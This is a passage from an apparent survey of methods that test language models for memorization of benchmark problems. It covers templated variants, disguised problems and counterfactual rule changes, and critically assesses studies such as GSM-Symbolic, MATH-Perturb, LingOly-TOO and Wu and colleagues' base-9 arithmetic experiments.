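An earlier critique, by Ivanova and colleagues in 2025, makes a similar statistical point. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a one-sample t-test to compare the average of the 50 variant scores with the score on the originals, and nearly every difference was significant. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the score on the originals is itself subject to chance and called for a two-sample test. In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under those assumptions.

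The choice greatly affects how unusual the original score appears. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the 50 variant scores averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 2.99 points. The t-test divides that deviation by the square root of 50, which puts the original score of 87.0% almost 19 standard errors above the average. If the originals count as just one more set, their score is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which is still unusual but far less extreme. This comparison also applies only to these 100 templates, while Długosz and colleagues resampled the templates to allow for other questions that could have been chosen.

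In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the idea that a reasoner's answers resemble coin flips. They give the example of a pupil who can solve every grade-school problem but no high-school problem. The pupil scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of each, but none of the pupil's answers is random. By the same logic, a model that understands a question should answer it correctly every time, whatever names appear in it. Gemma 2 9B did not always answer correctly, even when only the names changed.

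Consistency across variants is a reasonable standard for reliability, and changing only the names ensures that larger numbers don't cause the inconsistency. But inconsistency can't show that a model had seen the original problems. A model that makes random errors on 10% of all questions would be inconsistent across variants, yet on average it would score the same on the originals and the variants. Showing that it had seen the originals would require a gap between those scores larger than chance produces.

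### Edits that break the method

GSM-Symbolic's templates keep the solution method the same, so a model that has learned it from the original problem can reuse it. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes two kinds of edit to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Simple edits leave the original method valid, while hard edits change about as little of the text but make that method fail. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits by hand, and every edited problem has a different answer from its original.

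One original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of them the seats are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the first has to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. There are now 720 ordered choices. The second speaker has to sit in the middle, which leaves 20 of them, so the answer is 1/36.

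| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o1-mini** | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking** | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| **GPT-4o** | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| **MetaMath 13B** | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Simple edits lowered the scores of most of the 18 models only slightly. Older models' scores had fallen by 58% to 80% in relative terms on an earlier set of templates built from MATH, and Huang and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of progress.

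MATH has a public training half that developers may use and a test half that they should not, so comparing the two provides a control for the simple edits. After the edits, MetaMath 13B's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the training half but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test half. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training half and rose from 24.4% to 26.1% on the test half. If the edits had made the problems harder, scores should have fallen on both halves, so familiarity with the training problems is a much better explanation. Results for the larger models were mixed. GPT-4o lost 8 points on the training half and 1 on the test half, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 5 points on the training half and gained 3 on the test half, so both fit the pattern. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5 to 7 points on both halves, and GPT-4 Turbo lost points only on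 the test half.

The drops in accuracy on the hard edits can't be read this way, because those problems demand more skill by design. The evidence of recall comes instead from the wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12 to the edited seating problem, reducing the new condition to the old one. Another original problem asks for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and its edited version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave every solution it had found, as the original required.

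Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of these two models and attributed 8 of o1-mini's (40%) and 5 of Claude's (25%) to memorization. With so few errors, the percentages are very uncertain. A careless solver who had never seen the original problem could also overlook the order of the speakers and answer 1/12, so applying the old method is a sign of recall but needs other evidence to support it.

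A prompting experiment provides some of that support. When the researchers showed models the original problem and its solution before the hard version, the larger commercial models solved many problems they had previously failed, but also failed many they had previously solved. For most models, the net gain was under 5 points. A familiar method can evidently keep a model from finding a correct solution it would otherwise have found. The familiarity here came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure how often training has the same effect.

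### Consistency under small changes

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, looked at correct answers instead. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. For example, if Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights," Ava must be a knight and Ben a knave. If Ben's statement is changed to "At least one of us is a knight," the roles are reversed. A program can make such changes, check that the new puzzle has exactly one solution, and confirm that this solution differs from the original one.

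Their memorization score is:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. The score is the model's accuracy multiplied by one minus this ratio. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.30.

The score can rise without any memorization. A model with an independent 70% chance of solving each puzzle, old or new, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The score is therefore most informative when compared between puzzles the model trained on and puzzles it did not. Xie and colleagues made that comparison by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight people. Scores were higher on the training puzzles, at around 0.5 for those with eight people. Changes to the logic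 produced higher scores than changes to the wording, so the models had learned more than strings of text.

The same training made the models better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on smaller and larger ones. After GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with final answers but no worked steps, its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from near zero to 52%. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of that size, so it can't have memorized the ones in the test.

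Xie and colleagues report that memorization and generalization increased together during training. This is partly a result of how they calculate the memorization score, which multiplies accuracy on the training puzzles by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a change. If accuracy rises from 20% to 90% while that share drops from 80% to 50%, the score rises from 0.16 to 0.45 even though the model has become more consistent. Accuracy on new puzzles is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the formula.

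The result suggests that signs of memorization don't always mean a model can't reason. It also shows how a public generator can lose its value as a test, because anyone can use it to produce 10,000 practice puzzles, and a model that trains on them will do better on fresh ones. How well such training transfers seems to depend on the task. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 word problems with one added clause, it improved slightly on new problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two added clauses.

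### Generators with size settings

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks and tests 101 models on them. The easy group includes sorting and finding averages, the medium group includes number sequences, and the hard group includes puzzles such as Sudoku and graph colouring (colouring linked points so that no two neighbours match). A solver program checks each puzzle and lists every valid answer, so a model doesn't lose marks for finding an unexpected one. The generators also shrink any problem whose solution would use more than 85% of a model's output limit, which avoids one of the disputes over the Tower of Hanoi.

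Srivastava and colleagues calculate that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances, which would make an exact match with any training text very unlikely. But the count includes the generator's random seeds, and different seeds can produce the same puzzle. The standard eight-queens puzzle, for example, is a single problem whatever the seed. Even where the count is right, it makes only exact copies unlikely. Many books and web pages contain Sudoku, Fibonacci sequences and the eight queens, along with methods for solving them.

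They also report that models scoring above 90% on benchmarks such as GSM8K reach only about 50% on their generated tasks, and take this as a sign that older benchmarks overstate models' reasoning ability. But the generated tasks, which include Sudoku, are not matched in difficulty to GSM8K's word problems, so the difference in scores doesn't support this.

A size setting is more useful within one task, where it can show where a model starts to fail. Many open models did well on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with three to five disks and failed at six or more. Larger puzzles are not always harder, though. In puzzles where letters stand for digits in a sum, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, possibly because longer words give the solver more clues. Tools can also make size a poor measure of difficulty, because a program that solves a small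 puzzle will often solve a large one with no extra work from the model. GPT-5 scored 71.8% on the hard group with tools and 50.3% without them.

Larger instances are usually rarer in text as well as harder, as with the Tower of Hanoi, but Sudoku is an exception because nine-by-nine is the size that newspapers print. Models that solved 80% to 90% of four-by-four grids solved under 10% of nine-by-nine grids, and rarity is a poor explanation for that drop. The larger grid requires more search and 81 correct cells instead of 16, and either could be enough to cause the drop.

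## Variants that disguise the same problem

Questions generated from a template have new numbers but still look like ordinary word problems. Obfuscation instead keeps a problem's logic and replaces its names, symbols or spelling, so that a model can't recognize the problem or use what it knows about the subject. For example, "All cats are mammals and Tom is a cat, so is Tom a mammal?" could become "All wuggs are dests and Pim is a wugg, so is Pim a dest?" Both questions take one step of reasoning, but a model could answer the first from what it knows about cats.

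For the comparison to be fair, every solution step has to survive the replacement. Part of this condition fits in a formula. If *f*(*x*) is the correct answer to question *x*, and π is the replacement, then:

*f*(π(*x*)) = π(*f*(*x*))

Solving the disguised question should give the same result as solving the original and then disguising the answer. But a replacement can meet this condition and still ruin the problem, because the condition covers only the answer, not the steps that lead to it.

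### A careless letter swap

Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, illustrate the danger with a Turkish suffix that means "without", like the English "-less". Its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it:

| Last vowel | Suffix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **e or i** | -siz | *ev* (house), *evsiz* |
| **o or u** | -suz | *tuz* (salt), *tuzsuz* |
| **ö or ü** | -süz | *göz* (eye), *gözsüz* |
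| **a or ı** | -sız | *para* (money), *parasız* |

The two vowels in each row share a lip shape and a tongue position, and the suffix takes its vowel from the same row as the last vowel before it. A safe disguise replaces both vowels in a row with the two vowels from another row. For example, e and i could become o and u, o and u become ö and ü, ö and ü become a and ı, and a and ı become e and i. Then *evsiz* becomes *ovsuz* and *tuzsuz* becomes *tüzsüz*. The words look different, but a solver can still find the rule.

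A disguise that swaps only a and e turns *evsiz* into *avsiz* and *parasız* into *peresız*. Words whose last vowel is a or i now take -siz, and those with e or ı take -sız. No feature of sound separates these two groups, so the solver has to learn each vowel's suffix separately and can't work out the suffix for a vowel missing from the examples. The disguised answer key still matches the original, but the solver can no longer use the reasoning step that led to the answer.

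To avoid this, the team wrote separate replacement rules for each problem. For example, a problem might use the consonants p, t and k and their voiced partners b, d and g. If the solution depends on the pairs, each pair has to stay together, which allows 6 arrangements. If it depends only on which consonants are voiced, the letters can be rearranged freely within each group of three, which allows 36. The team also left some clues unchanged, such as the word *bòkòsè* in a problem about the language Taa. Many contestants had started by guessing that it was a borrowed word for "box", so respelling it would have made the problem harder.

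*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses looser disguises, many of which add work. A walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes a walk with six legs that ends in the same place. In another question, the number series 2, 4, 6, 8 becomes Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, but these are planets 2, 4, 5 and 6, so a solver who counts planets gets the wrong series. GPT-4o's performance fell by an average of 47% and GPT-5's by 27%. Since the disguised questions were harder, these drops can't be used to measure familiarity.

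### Why a score can fall

Even a careful disguise can lower a score in several ways, and each calls for a different control:

| Cause | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost knowledge** | The model can't use what it knew about the language, game or people | Remove the information needed to solve the problem and see what the model still gets right |
| **Misleading names** | The new names have meanings that conflict with their role in the problem | Compare real words with meaningless strings |
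| **Awkward tokens** | The new strings split into tokens that the model handles badly | Split the original text in the same way |
| **Extra load on memory** | The solver has to keep track of strange labels while working | Test people, and vary the number of steps |

These studies are mainly meant to detect score drops caused by lost knowledge, which includes both a memorized answer to the exact question and general knowledge of the subject. Using unpublished originals separates the two, because a model can know Welsh without having seen a particular Welsh puzzle. The other causes could lower the score even if the model knew nothing about the original's subject.

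### LingOly-TOO

A linguistics olympiad problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations. The solver works out the rules of the language and uses them to translate new examples. Khouja and colleagues took 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which secondary-school students can solve without knowing the languages. They created up to six disguised versions of each problem, which gave 6,995 question-answer pairs including the originals. An answer had to match the key exactly.

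In the March 2026 version of the study, the best models scored about 59% on the originals and at most 48% on the disguised problems. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised problems, with 81% on the easiest level and 31% on the hardest. Extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the disguised problems from 30% to 44%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

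GPT-5's score falls to 29% if only the worst result across the disguises of each question counts. Khouja and colleagues take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But the worst of six results will be below the average whenever the results vary, so some of this drop would occur even if no disguise were harder than another.

Disguising the problems lowered scores much more in some languages than in others. Scores fell by 59 points on both a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and by 57 on an Italian one. Across the benchmark, languages with more speakers tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was clear only at the two hardest of the five levels. The researchers suggest that when a model can't work out a hard problem, it can guess better in a language that is common in its training data. The number of speakers only roughly indicates the amount of training text. Finnish, for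 example, has only about five million speakers but is well represented online, and it had one of the largest drops.

### Testing for knowledge, memory and tokens

To find out how much models could answer from knowledge alone, the researchers removed the information needed to solve each problem. GPT-4o got 8% of the original questions right. For example, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples to learn from. It got only 2% of the disguised questions right. Llama 3.3 70B got 5% of the original questions and 3% of the disguised ones. Some of these correct answers were guesses at digits or single letters. On longer answers, which are hard to guess, GPT-4o got 7% of the original questions and 1% of the disguised ones.

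This shows that the disguise removed most of what GPT-4o could answer from knowledge alone. It doesn't measure the full value of that knowledge, which may help more when the examples are included. For instance, a model that partly remembers a Finnish ending may need only one example to confirm it.

The researchers also obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online:

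| Model | Originals | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning** | 25% | 20% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 25% | 15% |
| **GPT-4o** | 16% | 9% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 10% | 8% |

All four models did worse on the disguised versions even though they could not have memorized the answers, so memorized answers can't fully explain the drops on the main benchmark. Five problems are too few to show how much memorized answers contribute. The drops on these five could also have occurred because the models could no longer use their knowledge of the languages, or because of the disguise itself.

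The test for awkward tokens is less convincing. The researchers gave the multilingual model Aya 23 35B the same problems with the foreign words split up, either with dashes between the letters or with each letter as a separate token.

| Text | Originals | Disguised | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard tokens** | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
| **Dashes between letters** | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| **One token per letter** | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 |

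Splitting the words did not help with the disguised problems, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokens alone don't explain the drop. But splitting lowered the score on the originals almost as much as the disguise did, and the gap nearly disappeared when both versions were split with dashes. Familiar tokens may account for part of the advantage on the originals. Splitting a word may also stop the model from recognizing it, which would remove knowledge as well as familiar tokens. With scores this low, a floor effect could also have shrunk the gap, so a stronger model would be a much better test.

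The researchers also ran a small experiment on the difficulty of working with strange words. They gave four models the disguised versions of two problems along with the solution steps, and the average score rose from 66% to 76%. The models still got about a quarter of the answers wrong after being told the method, so finding the rules was not their only difficulty. Running the same experiment on the original problems would show whether the disguise caused the remaining errors.

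### The trial with 172 people

To measure how much harder the disguises made the problems, Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people who spoke only English and had a university degree. They randomly gave half of them an original problem and half a disguised one. Each person had up to 45 minutes to solve one of six fairly easy problems. The problems used languages that Google Translate could not help with, such as Kabyle and Warlpiri.

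People averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised problems, a drop of 5.7 percentage points. Adjusting for which problem each person received gives a drop of 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to almost 12 points. The problems were hard for this group, and only half of the participants beat the 9.2% expected from random guessing.

The reasoning models' scores on the same six problems fell by 5.8 points, about as much as people's. This comparison is the best control in the study, and on these problems it gives no sign that reasoning models relied on familiarity any more than people who had never seen the languages. The disguise itself seems to make the problems somewhat harder, even though two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that the solution steps were the same.

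It is less clear how the models as a whole compare with people, because the paper gives two different figures:

| | Originals | Disguised | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| **All models, main text** | 45% | 37% | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| **All models, appendix** | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.8 | 0.8 |

Models lost about twice as much as people in both points and log-odds according to the appendix, but the main text's figures show that they lost more in points and slightly less in log-odds. The two rows may average different sets of models, but the paper doesn't explain why the figures differ.

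The researchers offer two explanations for the drop in people's scores. The strange spelling may have made the problems look harder, so that people gave up sooner. People given disguised problems did spend slightly less time on them. Knowing English may also have helped people solve some of the original problems. The problem on Umbrian, an ancient language of Italy, included Latin words such as *populum*, which resembles "population". If so, part of people's drop also comes from no longer being able to use what they knew, and subtracting their whole drop from the models' drop removes too much.

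The trial can't explain the 59-point drop on the Japanese problem. The researchers chose languages that online tools and participants were unlikely to know, so the models probably had little knowledge of them to lose. The result for reasoning models therefore doesn't rule out a large effect of familiarity on problems in Japanese or Italian. To measure that effect, researchers could give the Japanese problem and its disguised versions to people who don't know Japanese. If these people scored almost as well on the disguised versions as on the original, lost knowledge would be the best explanation for the models' drop.

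### Mystery Blocksworld

Unlike olympiad problems, where the solver has to discover the rules, planning problems and games can state all their rules in the question. A solver then needs no outside knowledge, and disguising the problem changes only its labels.

The best-known early example is Mystery Blocksworld, which Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues developed in 2022 and 2023. In the original puzzle, Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The disguised version keeps the rules but calls picking up a block "attack", putting it down "succumb" and stacking it "overcome". GPT-4 solved about a third of the original puzzles and almost none of the disguised ones. Many people took this as evidence that language models could not plan.

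Reasoning models have done better on disguised puzzles than earlier models. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original puzzles, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the odd verbs. One possible reason for the lower score with random strings is that Mystery Blocksworld had been public for about two years, long enough for its vocabulary to enter training data, just as a fixed set of questions can. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all still did worse on disguised planning problems, but the drops were smaller than those reported for earlier models.

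### Games with renamed parts

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, compared three ways of disguising the same problems, using 35 games whose complete rules are written in a formal logic language. In the main test of the disguises, a model received the rules and a list of five moves and had to give the exact state of the game afterwards. The researchers replaced names such as "cell" and "capture" with numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2"), unrelated dictionary words such as "chair", or random strings of five to eight characters.

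| Share of final states fully correct | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues describe the losses as mild. That is fair for the two Gemini models on the study's other measure, which gives partial credit by dividing the number of facts that the model's answer shares with the correct state by the number of facts in either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.865 with the original names to 0.898 with random strings, but GPT-OSS's fell from 0.688 to 0.345. A wrong answer can also score high on this measure, since a chessboard with one piece in the wrong place still has most of its facts right.

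All four models gave the fewest fully correct answers when the names were dictionary words, which suggests that misleading meanings hurt performance. If a rule calls a game piece a "forest", the model has to ignore everything it associates with forests. Random strings lowered partial-credit scores the least for all four models. A random string usually splits into more tokens than a common word, so awkward tokenization is a poor explanation for these results. Świechowski and colleagues think placeholders cause trouble because they look alike, which makes "term17" easy to confuse with "term71".

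Lost knowledge of the games doesn't explain the pattern well either. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of fully correct states fell from 65% to 55% in chess and rose from 65% to 90% in checkers. In platformJumpers, a much more obscure game, it fell from 80% to 15%. If the models had relied mainly on knowledge of famous games, scores should have fallen most in chess and checkers. Each game had few attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain a 65-point drop.

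Familiar ideas can also hurt performance on the originals. The written rules of one game, farmers, leave out two rules that common sense would suggest, one of which is that you lose your old goods when you buy a different kind. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that these rules were missing, but during the test the models applied them anyway and gave the wrong state.

The results for longer sequences are consistent with an extra load on memory. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original names and placeholders grew from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten. But the wider gap doesn't show that the load increases as the game goes on, because errors accumulate even when the error rate per move stays the same. If a model got each move right 99% of the time with the original names and 97% with placeholders, that 2-point gap would grow to about 17 points over ten moves.

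### Renamed parts of a program

Programmers can choose almost any names for the variables and functions in a program without changing what it does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced these names in four ways: with placeholders, with strings of nearly identical characters, with terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and with misleading names, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers.

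How much renaming should matter depends on the task. When GPT-4o summarized a program for the game Minesweeper, it recognized the game from the original names. After the renaming, it only described line by line how the program updated a grid. On a benchmark of realistic programs, its scores for summarizing whole classes (groups of related functions) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. A human programmer would probably find this harder too, because names are often the only statement of what a program is for. The original and renamed versions therefore aren't equally difficult for this task, so the drop isn't good evidence of memorization.

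Predicting a program's output is a better test, since the names have no effect on the result. Changing the names lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 76.1% on the realistic programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on solutions to programming contests. Le and colleagues attribute these drops to names that prompt models to recall memorized patterns. But the contest programs had the larger drop, even though their original names were typically only about two characters long and conveyed little. The new names may simply have been harder to keep track of because they were longer and more confusing. Repeating the test with new one-letter names would help separate these explanations, because those names would be neither longer nor misleading. *EsoLang-Bench*, covered in an earlier section, goes further by changing the programming language itself.

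### Invented people and places

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones, making ten versions of every document. Rules kept the documents consistent, so if 9 injured and 5 dead made 14 casualties in the original, for example, the new numbers also had to add up. In one invented document, a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and forms a new council in 1949, and the question is how many years passed between the two events.

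The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, but only for one small model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on one type of question. The overall drops for the nine models ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 95.7% on the real documents and 92.3% on the invented ones. That is a small loss in points, but its error rate rose by 78%.

These drops are much smaller than those on the Japanese and Italian olympiad problems, probably because disguising the documents removed less useful knowledge. A model that knows Italian can translate a sentence without working out any rules, while the MemoReason documents contain everything needed to answer the questions. Most of these models also scored above 85% on the real documents, which leaves less room for a large drop in points.

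The researchers tested whether models were reciting real facts. If they were, their wrong answers about the invented documents should often have matched the answers for the real ones. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions did. When the researchers kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers, which should have made recall more likely, the rate for four models was still 2.0% to 3.2%.

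Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps in a less direct way, but their other results leave the cause open. All nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the disguise, but only three did significantly worse on those whose answers stayed the same. Memory of the real facts would have helped with both kinds of original question, so it is a poor explanation for the difference on its own. The new numbers may have made some calculations harder, or models may make more mistakes when the answer is an invented name.

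The effects of replacing names and numbers separately differed between models. On questions with unchanged answers, replacing only the names lowered OLMo 3 7B Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while replacing only the dates and numbers had little effect. For Qwen3.5-35B, replacing the dates and numbers lowered the score by 4.5 points, and the effect of replacing names was too small to distinguish from chance.

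The most direct test of familiarity used OLMo 3 7B Think, a model with public training data. The researchers counted how often the names in each document appeared in that data. If familiar names were helping, documents with more common names should have had larger drops, but they did not (the correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero). An average count of names is a crude measure of what a model knows about a subject, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of familiarity, but it makes the drops harder to attribute to exposure.

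The partly disguised documents provide some evidence that mixing real and invented facts lowers accuracy because the two conflict. For six of the seven models tested, accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced 50% to 80% of the names and numbers, and rose slightly when they replaced all of them. A partly disguised document might give a real person an invented birthplace, which would contradict facts in the model's training data. However, the recovery was less than one point for each model and could be due to chance.

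### The same structure in two sciences

A more ambitious approach changes the subject as well as the names. In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) used a language model to pair 144 science problems with problems from other sciences that were meant to require the same steps. In one pair, the solver must find the pressure of a gas in one problem and the acidity of a solution in the other. Both involve recalling a formula, inserting the numbers and calculating the result.

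Abdaljalil and colleagues then compared models with and without reasoning. They argue that if reasoning improved the procedure itself, it should help with both problems in a pair. Across five comparisons, reasoning corrected at least one wrong answer in 69 pairs. In 63 of these (91.3%), it corrected only one. They conclude that reasoning mostly helps models retrieve knowledge.

The figure can't support this conclusion, because unrelated gains would produce nearly the same result. Of the 288 questions, Qwen3-32B got 21 right only with reasoning turned on and 20 right only with it off. If the 21 gains had fallen on questions at random, about one pair would have improved on both problems, and the study found two such pairs. Because the gains and losses were nearly equal, many of the gains may have been chance.

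The pairs are not well matched either. The gas problem takes multiplication and division, while the acidity problem also takes a square root and a logarithm. In another pair, the solver calculates how fast a liquid flows when a pipe widens and how fast a gas passes through a membrane. The pipe problem gives diameters, which the solver must square, but the membrane problem gives the areas directly. At least one answer in the published examples is wrong, listing 0.6247 for a probability that should be about 0.88. The researchers also excluded 23% of the models' responses across all their tests, mostly because the output had been cut off.

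## Variants that change the rules

Researchers can also keep a problem's familiar labels and change its rules, which is the opposite of disguising it. For example, 27 + 62 equals 100 in base 9, but anyone who adds out of habit will answer 89. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so nine is written as 10. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, which gives 100.

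*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a problem with three parts: a task *f*, an input *x*, and a world *w* that fixes the rules. Here *f* is addition, *x* is the pair of numbers 27 and 62, and *w* is the number base. A template produces new questions by changing *x*, while a counterfactual variant changes *w*. A model that has learned addition as a general procedure should do about as well in either world, provided the work is the same.

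The changed rules also have to give a different answer from the original rules. In base 11 or base 16, 27 + 62 is still 89, because neither column reaches the base, so a model that ignored the instruction would get the sum right. This requirement is the main difference from a disguised problem, where a model that recognizes the original can still use a remembered solution. Under changed rules the remembered answer is wrong, so familiarity with the original hurts performance.

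Researchers who study cause and effect use "counterfactual" more strictly. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) reserve it for questions in which the solver must first infer something hidden. Suppose three trays of food cost $37, at $10 a tray plus an unstated fee, and the solver is asked what five trays would have cost. The solver has to infer the $7 fee before reaching $57. Base-9 addition has no hidden part, so by this definition it is just a new problem with stated conditions. Hiding a value lowered the accuracy of models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by 25% to 40%, but that drop reflects the effect of an extra step, not of an unfamiliar rule.

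### Eleven tasks in 2023

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2 on 11 tasks. None of these is a reasoning model, and the scores say little about current systems. These are some of GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual | Changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
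| **Add two-digit numbers** | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| **Predict a program's output** | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| **Give objects' coordinates** | Normal compass | Compass turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| **Draw an object with code** | Upright | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| **Judge whether a conclusion follows** | Mostly true premises | Premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
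| **Place fingers for guitar chords** | Standard tuning | Lowest string tuned down | 42.5% | 25.8% | 100% |

The last column gives the score on a comprehension check, a much easier question that a model can answer only if it has understood the new rule. For base 9, the model has to give the number that follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, but a model still counting in base 10 would answer 19. GPT-4 passed most of these checks, so misread instructions can't explain most of its failures.

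The weaker models often failed the checks. Claude's accuracy fell from 99.8% in base 10 to 0.2% in base 9 when it answered without written steps, but it also got only 47.5% of the base-9 checks right. GPT-3.5 passed 25.9% of the checks on lists indexed from 1. These models may not have understood the changed rules, so their scores don't show how well they could have reasoned under them.

Passing the check doesn't show that the main task is equally hard under both rules. Finding the next number takes at most a carry or two. Adding requires the whole table of single-digit sums, and a solver who hasn't memorized the base-9 table has to work out each entry.

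### Common and rare bases

The study's best evidence comes from comparing GPT-4's results across the changed bases. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but bases 8 and 16 are more common in text because programmers use them. GPT-4 should have done better in bases 9 and 11 if distance from base 10 caused its errors, and in bases 8 and 16 if rarity in text did.

| GPT-4's accuracy in addition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
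|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two digits, no examples** | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| **Two digits, 1 example** | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| **Two digits, 16 examples** | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| **Four digits, no examples** | 24.0% | 14.6% | 83.4% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

The fairest comparisons are between bases 8 and 9, which need no new digits, and between bases 11 and 16, which use letters as digits. Base 8 requires slightly more carrying than base 9, and base 16 has six letters to learn while base 11 has one. GPT-4 still did better in the more common base of each pair in every row, although its lead in base 16 is only 0.2 points in the last row. As with the pairs of common and rare ciphers, difficulty does not easily explain these results. Comparisons across the pairs are less reliable. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 did better in base 9 than in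 base 16, possibly because the letters made base 16 harder.

The compass task has a similar control. Swapping north with south takes as much work as swapping east with west, but GPT-4 scored 71% on the first and 23% on the second. Wu and colleagues point out that some plotting software flips the vertical axis, so the north–south swap may have been more familiar. PaLM 2 did better with north and south swapped (95%) than with the normal compass (84%). Claude, however, scored lower on the north–south swap (50%) than on the east–west swap (71%).

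The guitar results separate the two explanations less well. Of the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best on "drop D", the one guitarists use most. But drop D is also one of the smallest alterations, because it changes only one string.

### Were the tasks equally hard?

Wu and colleagues doubt that the two tasks in each pair were always equally difficult. For example, base 11 has an extra digit to reason about, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer than in base 10. The researchers also suggest that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

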